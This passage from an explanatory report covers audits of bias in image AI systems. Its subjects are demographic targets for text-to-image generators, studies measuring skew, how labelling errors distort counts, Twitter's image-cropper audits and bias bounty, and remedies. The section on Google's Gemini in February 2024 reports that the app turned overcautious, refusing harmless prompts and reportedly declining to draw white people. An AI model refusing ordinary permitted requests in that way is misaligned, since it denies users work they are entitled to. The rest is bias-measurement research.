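| Equal shares for four racial groups | 25 | 20 too few |
| Share of the US population | About 13 | About 8 too few |
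| Share of US lawyers | 5 | No bias |
| Fidelity to the prompt | Any number | No bias, since the prompt doesn't mention race |

The argument for equal shares is that pictures influence what people think is normal. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. Equal shares also need no outside statistics, but the target depends on the list of groups. OpenAI sorted people into seven racial groups, which would make an equal share about 14 percent, compared with 25 percent for four groups. Smith and colleagues object that equal shares ignore real proportions, and that a model can reach 50/50 while serving one group badly.

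If the target is population shares, a prompt such as "a person" should produce someone who could have been picked at random from the public. This target is easy to defend for prompts that don't mention a job or setting, but the team has to choose which country's population to match. A mix that matches the United States has far fewer Asian people than one that matches the world. OpenAI eventually aims to adapt such pictures to the user's location, which would mean different targets for users in different places.

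Occupational statistics are a suitable benchmark for someone who wants images to show a profession as it is today. Generators often do badly by this standard. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percent of US workforce figures. But accurate pictures can also repeat past exclusion. In the lawyer example, from *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model should reflect today's 5 percent or a more equal future. They leave that choice to the schools and companies that use the model.

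Fidelity to the prompt is the least controversial target. If a user asks for a Black lawyer, every picture should show one, and the pictures should look as good as those of a white lawyer. But this target doesn't help with prompts that leave race and gender open, which cause most of the dispute.

Statistics can't determine which target is right for open prompts. Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely justify the target they use, and that most never set a limit on how far a model may deviate from it. OpenAI published its mix without naming a single correct balance. This is reasonable for reporting results, since readers can apply their own target, but a team deciding whether to release a model needs a target, a limit and enough pictures per prompt. Twenty pictures per prompt, for example, are too few to check a limit of 5 points reliably.

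### Four neutral prompts and two opposite defaults

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested how two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, depict a person when the prompt gives almost no detail about them. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each model, for 3,200 images, and used DeepFace, an open software library, to label gender, race and age.

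Balestri measured skin tone separately, with software that evened out the contrast and corrected the colours, using the brightest background pixels as a reference for white. The software then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and sorted the remaining pixels into four clusters of similar colour. It averaged the largest clusters, taking enough of them to cover at least 36 percent of the skin, and matched the result to the nearest tone on the Monk scale and two other scales. Using the largest clusters reduces the influence of glare and deep shadow.

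| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini | Mean Monk tone, GPT Image 1.5 | Mean Monk tone, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |

Overall, 70.6 percent of the people GPT Image 1.5 drew were men, and 93.7 percent of the people Gemini drew were women. Pooling the two models gives 61.5 percent women, which looks like a fairly mild imbalance only because the models skew in opposite directions. Both drew mostly white people (96.9 percent for GPT Image 1.5 and 95.9 percent for Gemini). DeepFace labelled no one in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black.

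With 400 pictures per prompt, chance can't explain differences this large. But the overall figure for GPT Image 1.5 depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Without "someone", it would have been 85 percent men. An internal team could weight its prompts by how often users type them, which outsiders can't do.

Balestri also found that women had darker measured skin tones than men, and suggests that blush and other make-up may explain part of the difference. The results for individual prompts give this explanation little support. GPT Image 1.5 generated the most women for "someone", but its average skin tone was lightest for that prompt. Gemini generated almost only women for both "a person" and "someone", but the average skin tone differed by 0.65 tones between the two prompts.

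### Prompts that name a place, a job or a surname

Neutral prompts such as "a person" show whom a generator depicts by default, but not whether it adjusts for context. A model could match US demographics on that prompt and still draw the same mix of people for every US city, even where the cities' populations differ.

Mucher and colleagues tested image generators with prompts that are related to race without mentioning it. They used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, in phrases such as "a person from Baltimore". US courts already accept similar facts as indirect evidence of discrimination, for example when a lender turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each of Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the race of each person pictured, and the researchers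 compared the racial mix for each prompt with census data for that occupation, place or surname.

They measured the difference as a total variation distance. If *P* is the share of each group in the pictures and *Q* its share in the census, then

TVD = ½ × Σ |*P* − *Q*|

Suppose a city is 60 percent Black, 30 percent white and 10 percent Asian, and the pictures are 10 percent Black, 80 percent white and 10 percent Asian. The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0), or 0.5, so half the pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the city. Even a perfect generator would rarely score 0, because with 100 pictures and a mix like the United States' as a whole, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.06.

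The average distance was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. These averages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers picked jobs, places and names in which one racial group is especially common.

The results for single prompts are more useful. Surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, had distances below 0.1 on all three models. Distances were much larger for names and places with large Black populations. Imagen 4 Fast fell short of the census figure on every prompt where the Black share was above 5 percent, and only 172 of its roughly 15,000 pictures showed someone labelled Black. A test with neutral prompts might have shown that Black people were underrepresented, but it couldn't have shown that the shortfall was largest where they are most numerous.

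The researchers also measured skin tone and how much the faces resembled one another, and the models ranked differently on these measures. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones. In all three models, darker-skinned faces were more alike than lighter-skinned ones. In Imagen 4 Fast, the average similarity was 0.405 for the darkest faces and 0.183 for the next band, on a scale where 1 means the same face, though the darkest band had only 40 pictures. A generator could draw the right number of dark-skinned people and still give many of them nearly the same face.

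The prompts also specified a plain background and the style of an ID photo. This makes race and skin tone easier to label, but it leaves out the clothes and settings in which many stereotypes appear.

### When the labelling model is wrong

In an audit of a generator, the labels determine the result itself, because the team is counting them. Suppose a generator draws Hispanic people in 10 percent of its pictures. The labelling model recognises 80 percent of them but also labels 10 percent of everyone else Hispanic. The measured share is then

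0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

If the target is 17 percent, the generator appears to match it exactly, although it is 7 points short.

A team that knows the labelling model's error rates can undo this. If *a* is the share of group members the model recognises and *b* is the share of other people it wrongly adds to the group, then

true share = (measured share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Here that gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10 percent. To estimate *a* and *b*, the team has people label a random sample of the pictures.

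Mucher and colleagues did part of this check by having two team members label 300 pictures. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini. For the Hispanic label, agreement among all three was only 0.463. Gemini tended to label people Hispanic when the human reviewers saw them as white.

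This makes one of the results doubtful. Imagen 4 Fast seemed to draw too many Hispanic people for place names, but a human might have labelled some of them white. The formula can't fully correct for this because the human reviewers also disagreed with each other about who looked Hispanic, so there are no reliable labels for calculating *a* and *b*.

Balestri treats DeepFace's labels as consistent stand-ins for appearance, not as the truth, and reports no comparison with human labels. That comparison would have been worthwhile because Gemini's pictures for "a person" averaged a Monk skin tone of about 5, the middle of the scale, while DeepFace labelled nearly all the people in Gemini's pictures as white. Both measurements could be right, but the racial result depends on a single program.

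Small labelling errors can distort a count, like OpenAI's, of prompts that produce varied images. If a labelling model mistakes 2 percent of men for women, a set of 20 images that each show a man has a 33 percent chance of appearing to include at least one woman.

### Separating the generator from a prompt rewriter

Many products change a user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. A language model may add details of setting and style, or demographic words such as "female" to make the pictures more varied. Smith and colleagues describe adding demographic words as a patch, since it leaves the generator's own associations in place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and web searches to develop a basic prompt into a finished picture. A skew in the pictures could therefore come from the generator or from the steps that prepared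 its prompt.

An internal team can distinguish the possible sources of unequal treatment by saving the rewritten prompts and running the generator in several ways. In this invented example, the user's prompt is "a doctor".

| What the generator receives | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|
| The rewritten prompt, as in the product | 45% |
| The user's own words | 20% |
| The rewritten prompt without words for gender or race | 25% |

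Without the rewriter, the generator draws mostly men. The rewriter raises the share of women by 25 percentage points, to 45 percent. Words about gender or race account for 20 of those points, and other details, such as the type of clinic, account for 5. Engineers who saw only the 45 percent figure might think the generator was nearly balanced, but customers who used it without the rewriter would still get mostly men. A fairly balanced generator can also produce too many men if the rewriter repeatedly refers to the doctor as "he".

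This test is harder when one model does both jobs. OpenAI built 4o image generation into its chat model, so there may be no separate text to save. The team can still run the same prompts with thinking mode on and off, or with and without the product's standing instructions.

Outsiders usually can't run these tests. Balestri used Google's generator through Google Cloud and OpenAI's through Microsoft's Azure, and these developer services may prepare prompts differently from the Gemini and ChatGPT apps. Balestri suggests that the many women in Gemini's images may be an overcorrection for male bias in the training data, and that GPT Image 1.5 may have stayed closer to its training data. Google and OpenAI could check this guess by running the generators alone.

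If the generator is responsible, auditors next check its training pictures. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training set but only about 10 percent of those in the generated pictures. The model had exaggerated an existing imbalance, much as argmax did in Twitter's cropper. The preference scorers that developers use to filter training pictures could add further skew.

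The team should also label the pictures that safety filters block. If a filter removes more pictures of women than of men, users will see fewer women than the generator produced.

### The Gemini episode of February 2024

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app drew Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, as Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports. Users also complained that it refused to draw white people. Google stopped the app from drawing people about three weeks after launching the feature.

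Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gives the company's own account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He explains that Google wanted the app to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players probably wants to see more than one ethnicity, so the company tuned the feature to show a range of people. The tuning failed to account for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts.

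Google had applied a correction that was sensible for open prompts, such as "a football player", to prompts that weren't open. Raghavan's examples of requests the app should follow exactly are "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog". In a test with only open prompts, the correction would have looked like an improvement. To catch the fault, the test also needs prompts that specify a person's race or gender and prompts about particular historical groups. The team also has to count refusals, because a refused prompt produces no picture to label and would otherwise drop out of the results.

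Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed the generator, the prompts it received, or both, so the episode isn't evidence about prompt rewriting specifically.

OpenAI's 2025 tests checked for this kind of fault using prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which the company expected a particular result, and measured how often the pictures matched it. DALL·E 3 scored 92 percent and 4o image generation scored 97 percent. The newer model also drew a wider range of people for open prompts, so a model can produce more variety without becoming less accurate.

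### What OpenAI and Google publish

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that it would use entropy and the share of varied prompts to track its progress on gender. Neither measure appears in the ChatGPT Images 2.0 card or in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Both cards focus on whether hostile prompts can produce prohibited images. For version 2.5, OpenAI breaks those results down by type of content, such as violence or hate, and tests the changes for statistical significance. It does not report the demographics of the people shown in response to prompts such as "a doctor".

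Google publishes even less about representation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) contain detailed ratings of picture quality and list the kinds of safety tests the company ran, but give no results by gender, race or skin tone. Google states in DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* that specialised teams, working independently of the developers, evaluated representation. In Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, it advises business customers to test the models themselves.

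Outsiders can't track how a model changes unless its developer regularly publishes figures. OpenAI reported that 67 percent of the single people drawn by 4o image generation were white. Balestri reported 96.9 percent for GPT Image 1.5, a later version. The model may have become less varied, or differences in the prompts and labelling software may explain the whole gap. OpenAI could settle this by running its 2025 prompts on each new version and publishing the results.

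## What these audits miss, and who can check them

An audit can only find faults that its test images trigger. In 2020, some Twitter users complained that the cropper cut photos of women down to their chests or legs. Two teams later tested the same model for this. One found that at most 3 crops in 100 missed the head, while the other found that the model cropped to the body in 41 percent of its photos.

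### Two tests of body crops

Yee and colleagues ran the smaller test as part of Twitter's own audit. They randomly picked 100 photos of women and 100 of men from WikiCeleb, their collection of photos of notable people. Every photo was at least 1.25 times as tall as wide, which made it more likely to show a whole body. Each also had more than one area with high saliency scores, so the crop could plausibly land outside the head. The few crops that missed the head landed on details such as a badge or jersey number, and this was equally true of women and men.

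The auditors also tried ten photos per gender that showed bare skin, such as sleeveless or low-cut tops. The high scores were again on heads and jerseys. A fault that affected a quarter of such photos would still have about a 6 percent chance of appearing in none of the ten.

Prabhu and colleagues started with the pictures users had complained about. Most showed women at full length on a red carpet, at events such as the Emmys or the ESPY sports awards, in front of a wall covered with logos. The researchers collected 336 similar photos from seven albums that Disney's television division had posted online. They ran Twitter's cropper on them, labelled the crops by hand, and found that 138 showed the body instead of the face.

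The logos explain most of the difference between the two tests. Twitter's model gave high scores to text as well as faces. In many red-carpet photos, the highest-scoring point was on a sponsor's name beside the woman's body, or on something she was wearing, so the crop around that point showed her torso. If the point was on a logo near her head, the crop still looked normal.

Both results can therefore be true. Suppose the cropper misses the head in 2 percent of ordinary photos and 41 percent of red-carpet photos. If 3 in every 100 test photos come from red carpets, the cropper will miss the head about 3 percent of the time overall. A random sample of notable people contains few such photos, so it can't show how badly the cropper handles them.

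Neither figure is the rate for photos that ordinary users posted. The 41 percent also depends on which events the researchers included, because the rate ranged from 19 percent in one Emmys album to 79 percent in one ESPYs album. Prabhu and colleagues give a confidence interval of 36 to 46 percent, which treats every photo as independent, but photos in the same album usually share a backdrop. If each album counts as one observation, the average is 47 percent, with a margin of error of about 22 points.

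The red-carpet photos also showed only women, so the test can't show whether the cropper treated women worse than men. To find out, a team would need photos of men in front of the same walls.

The researchers ran the same 336 photos through Google's cropping tool and through Apple's model combined with Twitter's cropping rule. Google's crop cut into the face in only three photos, and the crop based on Apple's model always centred on the face. Since the Apple test used Twitter's cropping rule, the rule can't explain why Twitter's crops were worse. Apple says its model also responds to text. Prabhu's *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"* suggests two possible sources for the unusual attraction to logos: the pruning that made Twitter's model faster, or third-party data used during pruning. Twitter's engineers could have tested the effect of pruning by running the original, larger networks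 on the same photos.

### One set of portraits, three croppers

The layout of the test pictures matters as much as their content. Prabhu and colleagues made 3,000 pictures laid out like the Obama and McConnell image, with one face at the top, another at the bottom and white space between them. The portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers stated their own race and gender. The researchers made 500 pictures for each pairing of groups and recorded which face remained after cropping.

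| Faces in the picture | Twitter | Apple | Google | Google, neither face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women / Black women | 409 / 91 | 104 / 396 | 180 / 209 | 111 |
| White men / Black men | 294 / 206 | 137 / 363 | 128 / 265 | 107 |
| White women / white men | 351 / 149 | 183 / 317 | 119 / 287 | 94 |
| Black women / Black men | 269 / 231 | 339 / 161 | 120 / 294 | 86 |
| White women / Black men | 448 / 52 | 111 / 389 | 99 / 299 | 102 |
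| White men / Black women | 244 / 256 | 115 / 385 | 193 / 196 | 111 |

Twitter's model chose the white woman over the Black woman in 82 percent of pictures, and Apple's chose the Black woman in 79 percent of the same pictures. The portraits alone therefore can't explain either result. Google's tool often cropped to the white space in the middle. An audit that recorded only which face scored higher would miss this failure.

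The paper describes much higher rates of erasure for Black people in both pairings that mix race and gender, but its counts for Twitter's model support this only for Black men beside white women. The model kept the Black man in 52 of 500 such pictures, while it kept the Black woman in slightly more than half of the pictures that paired her with a white man.

In Twitter's audit, the preference for white women over Black women was 57 percent, far below the 82 percent here. Chance is unlikely to explain the 25-point difference. *The Chicago face database* (Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink, 2015) describes the database's first release, which has 48 Black women and 37 white women. Even if the test here used only those portraits, the margin of error for new people would be about 12 points. The two tests used different photos, layouts and backgrounds, any of which could have changed the size of the preference.

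The auditors suggested that light skin won because it stood out against dark backgrounds. Ma and colleagues photographed everyone in the same grey T-shirt under the same lamps, then placed each portrait on plain white. Dark skin stands out more against white, so Black faces should have won if this contrast hypothesis were right. With Twitter's model, they lost among both women and men.

This is strong evidence against contrast with the background as the main cause. It doesn't rule out contrast within the face, such as dark eyes against light skin. The auditors also proposed this explanation, and a white background doesn't change that contrast. Apple's results, however, fit the background explanation, and Apple listed contrast in a presentation as one of the main influences on its model's scores.

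Yee and colleagues had cited Prabhu's 92 trials from 2020 in support of the contrast hypothesis. Those trials used the same database, but the Black face won 52 of them. In the later test, the white face won about 70 percent of the pictures that paired a Black person with a white person. If Prabhu's 92 pictures had a similar mix of women and men, the white face should have won about 64 of them, but it won 40. Chance can't plausibly explain a shortfall that large. Either Prabhu arranged the pictures differently or the model itself changed, or both must have happened.

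Prabhu and colleagues distrust the way test images are arranged. They report that they could transform the results by changing the lighting, the brightness of the background or the ratio of height to width. They warn that this made it "worryingly easy to ethics-wash the survival ratios in any direction", so a company or a critic could choose a set-up that gave the desired verdict. For their own tests, they used a fixed layout copied from the Obama and McConnell picture.

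Yee and colleagues found much less sensitivity when they resized or stacked their photos, but they tried only a few variations. A team could choose several layouts and backgrounds before it runs the model, preferably ones common in users' posts, and publish the result for each. If the preference ranges from 40 percent in one layout to 80 percent in another, that range is more informative than any single figure.

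### What the labels left out

WikiCeleb had labels for race and gender, so Twitter's audit could find only racial and gender gaps. The audit also left out people of genders other than male and female, because Wikidata had too few of them. Twitter learned about other problems in August 2021, when it held what it called the first algorithmic bias bounty. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and Twitter similarly offered prizes for showing how its cropper could harm people.

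The contest ran for a week. According to Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, more than 30 individuals and teams entered, including a high school student. Five of them shared $7,000 in prize money. Kulynych won with the edited faces described earlier, and Twitter described the other winners in a blog post:

| Prize | What the entry found or showed |
|---|---|
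| Second place | In pictures of several people, the model rarely chose someone with white hair; the entry also studied group photos that included people with disabilities |
| Third place | In memes, the model treated English and Arabic script differently, favouring English |
| Most innovative | The model preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalizable | Adding a simple border around a picture could prevent the crop |

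Other entries dealt with veterans and religious groups. Another showed that the cropper tended to focus on the last panel of a comic strip, which gave away the ending.

More labels would have revealed some of these problems. For example, the auditors could have tested for age bias by adding age labels to WikiCeleb. Disability is harder to test because many disabilities don't show in a photo and public records of them are patchy. No dataset of photographed people, however well labelled, could have revealed the problems with script and emojis, because the pictures that reveal them may not contain a person.

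Kendra Clarke, a member of Twitter's ethics team, said that finding all of this "would have taken us a year". But the contest was better at finding problems than at measuring them. A week is little time to collect a large sample. The scoring rewarded entries for the kind of harm they showed, how many people it could affect and whether it affected several marginalised groups at once. Twitter chose this scheme partly to draw attention to representational harm, which researchers had studied less. An internal team would still have to measure how often each problem occurs in users' pictures.

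Twitter concluded from the entries that the biases seemed to be part of the model itself, and that such biases often come from training data. The entries are weaker evidence for the claim about training data, because participants could test the model but couldn't retrain it on different data.

Few people supplied that gaze data. Paola Lopez, in a chapter of *Algorithmic Regimes* (Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, 2024), reports that one of the three public datasets recorded 15 viewers looking at about 1,000 images. Another had 120 viewers, 24 for each image, and the third recorded mouse movements instead of eye movements. Many of the viewers were young, often undergraduates, and their habits could have shaped previews for millions of users.

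Lopez also explains why auditing the training data would be difficult. A team would have to decide whether to count the people in the pictures or the attention each of them received. It would then have to account for people in the foreground attracting more attention than people at the back.

### After the test

An audit tests a model on the pictures the team has at the time. The gap that users experience can change later even if nobody changes the model. For example, the cropper misses the head in 2 percent of ordinary photos and 41 percent of red-carpet photos. If the share of red-carpet photos rises from 3 to 20 percent, perhaps because more entertainment magazines join the site, the overall miss rate rises from about 3 to 10 percent.

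New users can have a similar effect. A site that expands into Arabic-speaking countries will receive many more pictures with Arabic text, so any weakness in handling them will affect many more people. Changes to the product matter too, because a narrower preview cuts out more of each picture. A team can watch for these changes by labelling a new random sample of uploads every few months, comparing its mix of pictures with the test set's, and rerunning the audit when the two have diverged.

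### What equal selection rates can't settle

Yee and colleagues argue that even if the cropper had passed their main measure, demographic parity, that would not have ruled out harm, because the harm in a crop depends on what the picture shows. In their example, a photo shows a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, and being cropped out means something different if the two are software engineers than if they are criminals.

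Equal totals can hide bias that depends on context. Suppose a cropper handles 100 photos of engineers and 100 photos of people under arrest, each showing one light-skinned and one dark-skinned person. It keeps only the light-skinned person in 70 of the engineer photos and only the dark-skinned person in the other 30. In the arrest photos, the numbers are reversed. The cropper keeps each group in 100 of the 200 photos, so it meets demographic parity while repeating a stereotype in both settings. A team could find the pattern by splitting the photos by context, but it would first have to think of the right context.

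Body crops raise the same difficulty. A crop to a woman's torso can demean her even if the cropper crops men this way just as often, because people have long treated women's bodies as objects. The picture looks just as bad when a jersey number or a logo attracted the crop, and viewers don't know that it did.

Measuring parity also leaves out who chooses the crop. A cropper with perfectly equal rates would still select which part of a user's photo represents that user in public. Yee and colleagues object to the assumption behind automatic cropping, that every picture has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, which a model can predict from eye movements. Prabhu criticizes the same assumption because where people look changes over the first few seconds, yet Twitter's model produced one fixed map for each picture. He adds that the company never explained which moment the map was meant to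 capture.

Lopez adds that the cropper scored points in a picture without identifying people. To force equal rates, engineers would have to add software that finds faces and classifies their race and gender, and that software would have its own biases. Guaranteeing equal rates does require this, but engineers can often narrow a gap without classifying anyone, for instance by replacing the argmax rule.

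Measuring parity is still worthwhile. Yee and colleagues call it a useful signal of systematic differences in treatment, and it can show how often a model leaves a group out, which an argument about the meaning of pictures can't. Teams can also use it to compare a model before and after a change. A failed parity test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a large gap needs explaining, while all the harms above can occur even when rates are equal.

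### What outsiders could check

Twitter released its cropper's code with documentation, which let outside researchers reproduce the method and test the cropper on their own pictures. Prabhu praises both the code and the documentation, and his red-carpet and portrait tests depended on that release.

His main complaint is that Twitter withheld the list of WikiCeleb photos. When researchers asked for it, the company replied that the images and their web addresses "were not Twitter's to share publicly" and that the paper gave enough detail for others to write the same query. That is reasonable if the aim is to repeat the method, but a new query won't return exactly the same photos, because volunteers keep editing Wikidata. Without the original list, outsiders can't check whether a few striking portraits produced much of the gap or whether the labels were right. Prabhu and colleagues compiled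 their own red-carpet set as a list of web addresses, which lets others find the photos without receiving copies.

Prabhu also objects that the paper never mentions the pre-launch tests, which Twitter had outlined in a blog post without giving the photos or scores. He asks what changed between those tests and the audit. The earlier tests may have been too small to find the bias. Or engineers may have altered the model after those tests and introduced the bias, in which case the lesson would be to retest after every update.

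The third objection is that Twitter had thousands of posts about bad crops on its own site and didn't use them as test cases. The auditors illustrated the cropper with a new picture of Obama and McConnell, made from photos on Wikidata, instead of the one that had gone viral. Obama could score higher in the new picture, but Prabhu confirmed that the model chose McConnell in the viral one.

Complaints can't show how often a model fails, but they are a good guide to what a test set should contain. Prabhu's team found the problem with logos by looking at what the users' pictures had in common, and Twitter's auditors could have done the same before drawing their random sample.

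Lopez argues that the bounty gave participants hardly more meaningful access than users had before, because they could submit pictures and see the results but couldn't examine the model's inner workings, which Kulynych called a significant challenge. But participants also received the saliency scores, which ordinary users never saw and which show by how much a face lost. Kulynych's method of raising a face's score step by step would have been far harder with only the finished previews.

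Kayser-Bril also criticises Twitter for opening a relatively unimportant model, when the ones that rank posts or match users with advertisements would have mattered more. He doubts that outsiders will keep doing this work for so little money. Twitter paid its five winners less in total than the average reward for one security flaw, which was over $10,000, and about 25 entrants received nothing. Companies pay well for security flaws because customers care about them and the law requires firms to disclose data breaches. In 2021, he saw no comparable pressure over bias, because the people it affects are mostly not paying customers and regulators lacked the staff to investigate.

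Outside tests can't replace an internal team, because only insiders can retrain the model or change the product. Sasha Costanza-Chock, whose work on design justice Twitter's auditors cite, welcomed Twitter's decision to open up the cropper but said companies also need internal "bias and harms teams" (Berkman Klein Center, *Behind the scenes*, 2021).

### What became of Twitter's team

Twitter lost its internal team about 15 months after the bounty. Two of the three people who wrote the audit belonged to the team, which was called ML Ethics, Transparency and Accountability. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Gizmodo reported that around half a dozen members of the team posted in early November that they had lost their jobs. The team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email. VentureBeat reported that the company had let the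 whole team go.

The cuts ended the work on cropping and Twitter's promised follow-up, which was to use the bounty's scoring scheme in its own risk assessments and look for similar problems in its other models. Outsiders still had the paper and the code, but the people who knew why the auditors had made each choice no longer worked at Twitter.

Other companies were also cutting their AI ethics teams. Fortune (2023) reported that these researchers were among the first to lose their jobs as technology firms reduced costs. Google disputed this account of its staffing and said it was still investing in the work. Microsoft and Meta told the magazine that ethics remained central to their research.

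In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), Chowdhury later said that people had misread the team's scientific work as part of a liberal political agenda. If managers see an audit team's work as political, the team may be vulnerable however good its measurements are. Interviews at other companies point to more ordinary obstacles. In the review of 161 studies described earlier, some early fairness testing relied on one person's initiative, and such work can stop when that person leaves.

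Little is public about how people inside Twitter made decisions. Lopez worked from Twitter's papers and posts, which present the company as a single actor, and she recommends interviewing its former researchers. They could explain, for example, who decided to withhold the image list and whether anyone proposed testing the users' pictures.

The code that X has released more recently lacks the real ranking weights, so outsiders can't run it to measure how the system treats different groups. OpenAI's 2025 figures for 4o image generation describe the mix of people in the pictures but don't show whether a skew comes from the generator, the prompts or the filters. Twitter's auditors, by contrast, tested some possible causes of unequal treatment.

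## Turning findings into fixes

Once a team knows which part of the system causes a gap, it can look for a fix for that part. Every fix has drawbacks, and these sometimes affect people who don't benefit from it.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training images of a group, or too little variety among them | Collect more and retrain | Money, and time to get people's consent |
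| Wrong training labels | Relabel the images and retrain | Annotators' time |
| Dark or blurred photos from users | Ask for a better photo | Some groups have to try again more often |
| Compression | Remove less of the model | A slower product |
| Threshold | Move it | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other |
| Decision rule | Replace it | Results that users may find harder to predict |
| An unreliable or harmful label | Withdraw it | Everyone loses the label, and the model stays as it was |
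| A task with no correct answer | Let users choose, or remove the model | More work for users, or less automation |

Some remedies move a gap to a place the team isn't measuring. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* reports that some face-matching errors that had looked like unfairness came from dark or blurry photos. The company concedes that such photos can be more common in some groups than in others. It therefore added a check that flags bad lighting, blur, covered faces and awkward head angles, and a sample app that tells people how to take a better picture.

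Suppose a face login fails for 10 in 100 dark-skinned users and 4 in 100 light-skinned users. The team adds a quality check that rejects 8 of those 10 photos and 2 of those 4. Among the remaining photos, the failure rate is about 2 percent for both groups, so the gap seems to have disappeared. But 8 percent of dark-skinned users now have to retake their photo, compared with 2 percent of light-skinned users, so the team has to count rejected photos as well as failed logins.

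### Twitter's six options

Twitter's auditors had found a preference without establishing its cause, in a task with no correct answer. They therefore compared different ways of choosing a crop instead of ways to repair the model. Yee and colleagues rate six options:

| Option | How it works | User control | Automation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | Crop around the highest-scoring point | None | Full | High |
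| Sampling | Pick a point at random, with higher scores more likely to win | None | Full | Reduced |
| Averaging | Crop around the average position of the high-scoring points | None | Full | Reduced |
| Choice among several points | Offer the user the top few points | Some | Some | Greatly reduced |
| Point picked by the user | Crop around it | Full | None | None |
| No crop | Show the whole picture, with padding if necessary | The picture appears as uploaded | Full | None |

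Sampling and averaging reduce the risk that a tiny difference in scores decides who stays in a picture with several high-scoring points. Both still rely on the model's scores, so they would keep part of any preference.

Averaging can also pick a spot with nothing of interest in it. Suppose the best points on the two faces in the tall picture of Obama and McConnell had equal scores and lay 400 and 2,600 pixels from the top. Their average is 1,500 pixels down, in the white space between the faces, so the preview would show neither man.

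If the software offers several points, the user can choose between them, but the top three might all lie on the same face. The software would have to spread them out to give the user a real choice. If the user instead picks a point directly, one tap is enough for every preview shape, though many people won't want to bother. Both options give control to the person who posts the picture, who may not be one of the people in it.

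Showing the whole picture needs no model, but very tall or wide pictures shrink until they are too small to make out. A team can also combine the options. For example, the software could crop automatically and ask the user to confirm only when the top points are far apart.

These ratings are the auditors' judgements, and the auditors call for user studies to test them. One rating looks doubtful, because they expect sampling to satisfy users on more pictures than argmax does but also warn that it will sometimes pick a dull part of the picture. They suggest automatic cropping may still suit products with less sensitive pictures, less variety and smaller audiences.

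### What Twitter changed

Twitter chose something close to the last option. In March 2021 it began testing a change to its iOS and Android apps that showed photos with standard aspect ratios in full to a small group of people. Twitter says the feedback was positive, but gives no figures. It launched the change for everyone in May. The update also let people see how a photo would look before they posted it.

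Wired reported two weeks after the launch that Twitter still used the cropper on its website, for tweets with several images and for thumbnails, although it planned to stop using it on the website. Twitter now cropped very tall or wide photos to the centre. A centre crop doesn't depend on faces, so it can't favour one over another, but it would reduce the Obama and McConnell picture to white space.

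The audit's results can't have started this change, though they probably strengthened the case for it. Twitter promised to rely less on the cropper in October 2020, a month before the auditors collected their photos, and its chief design officer had favoured dropping the crop since the complaints began. When Wired asked who had the final say over whether a model was too unfair to use, Twitter didn't answer.

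### Did publicity fix the face classifiers?

*Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, is a better test of whether measurements lead to repairs because researchers later repeated it. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the August 2018 versions of the same three products on the same parliamentary portraits. They also tested products from two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face recognition company.

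| Share misclassified (%) | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |

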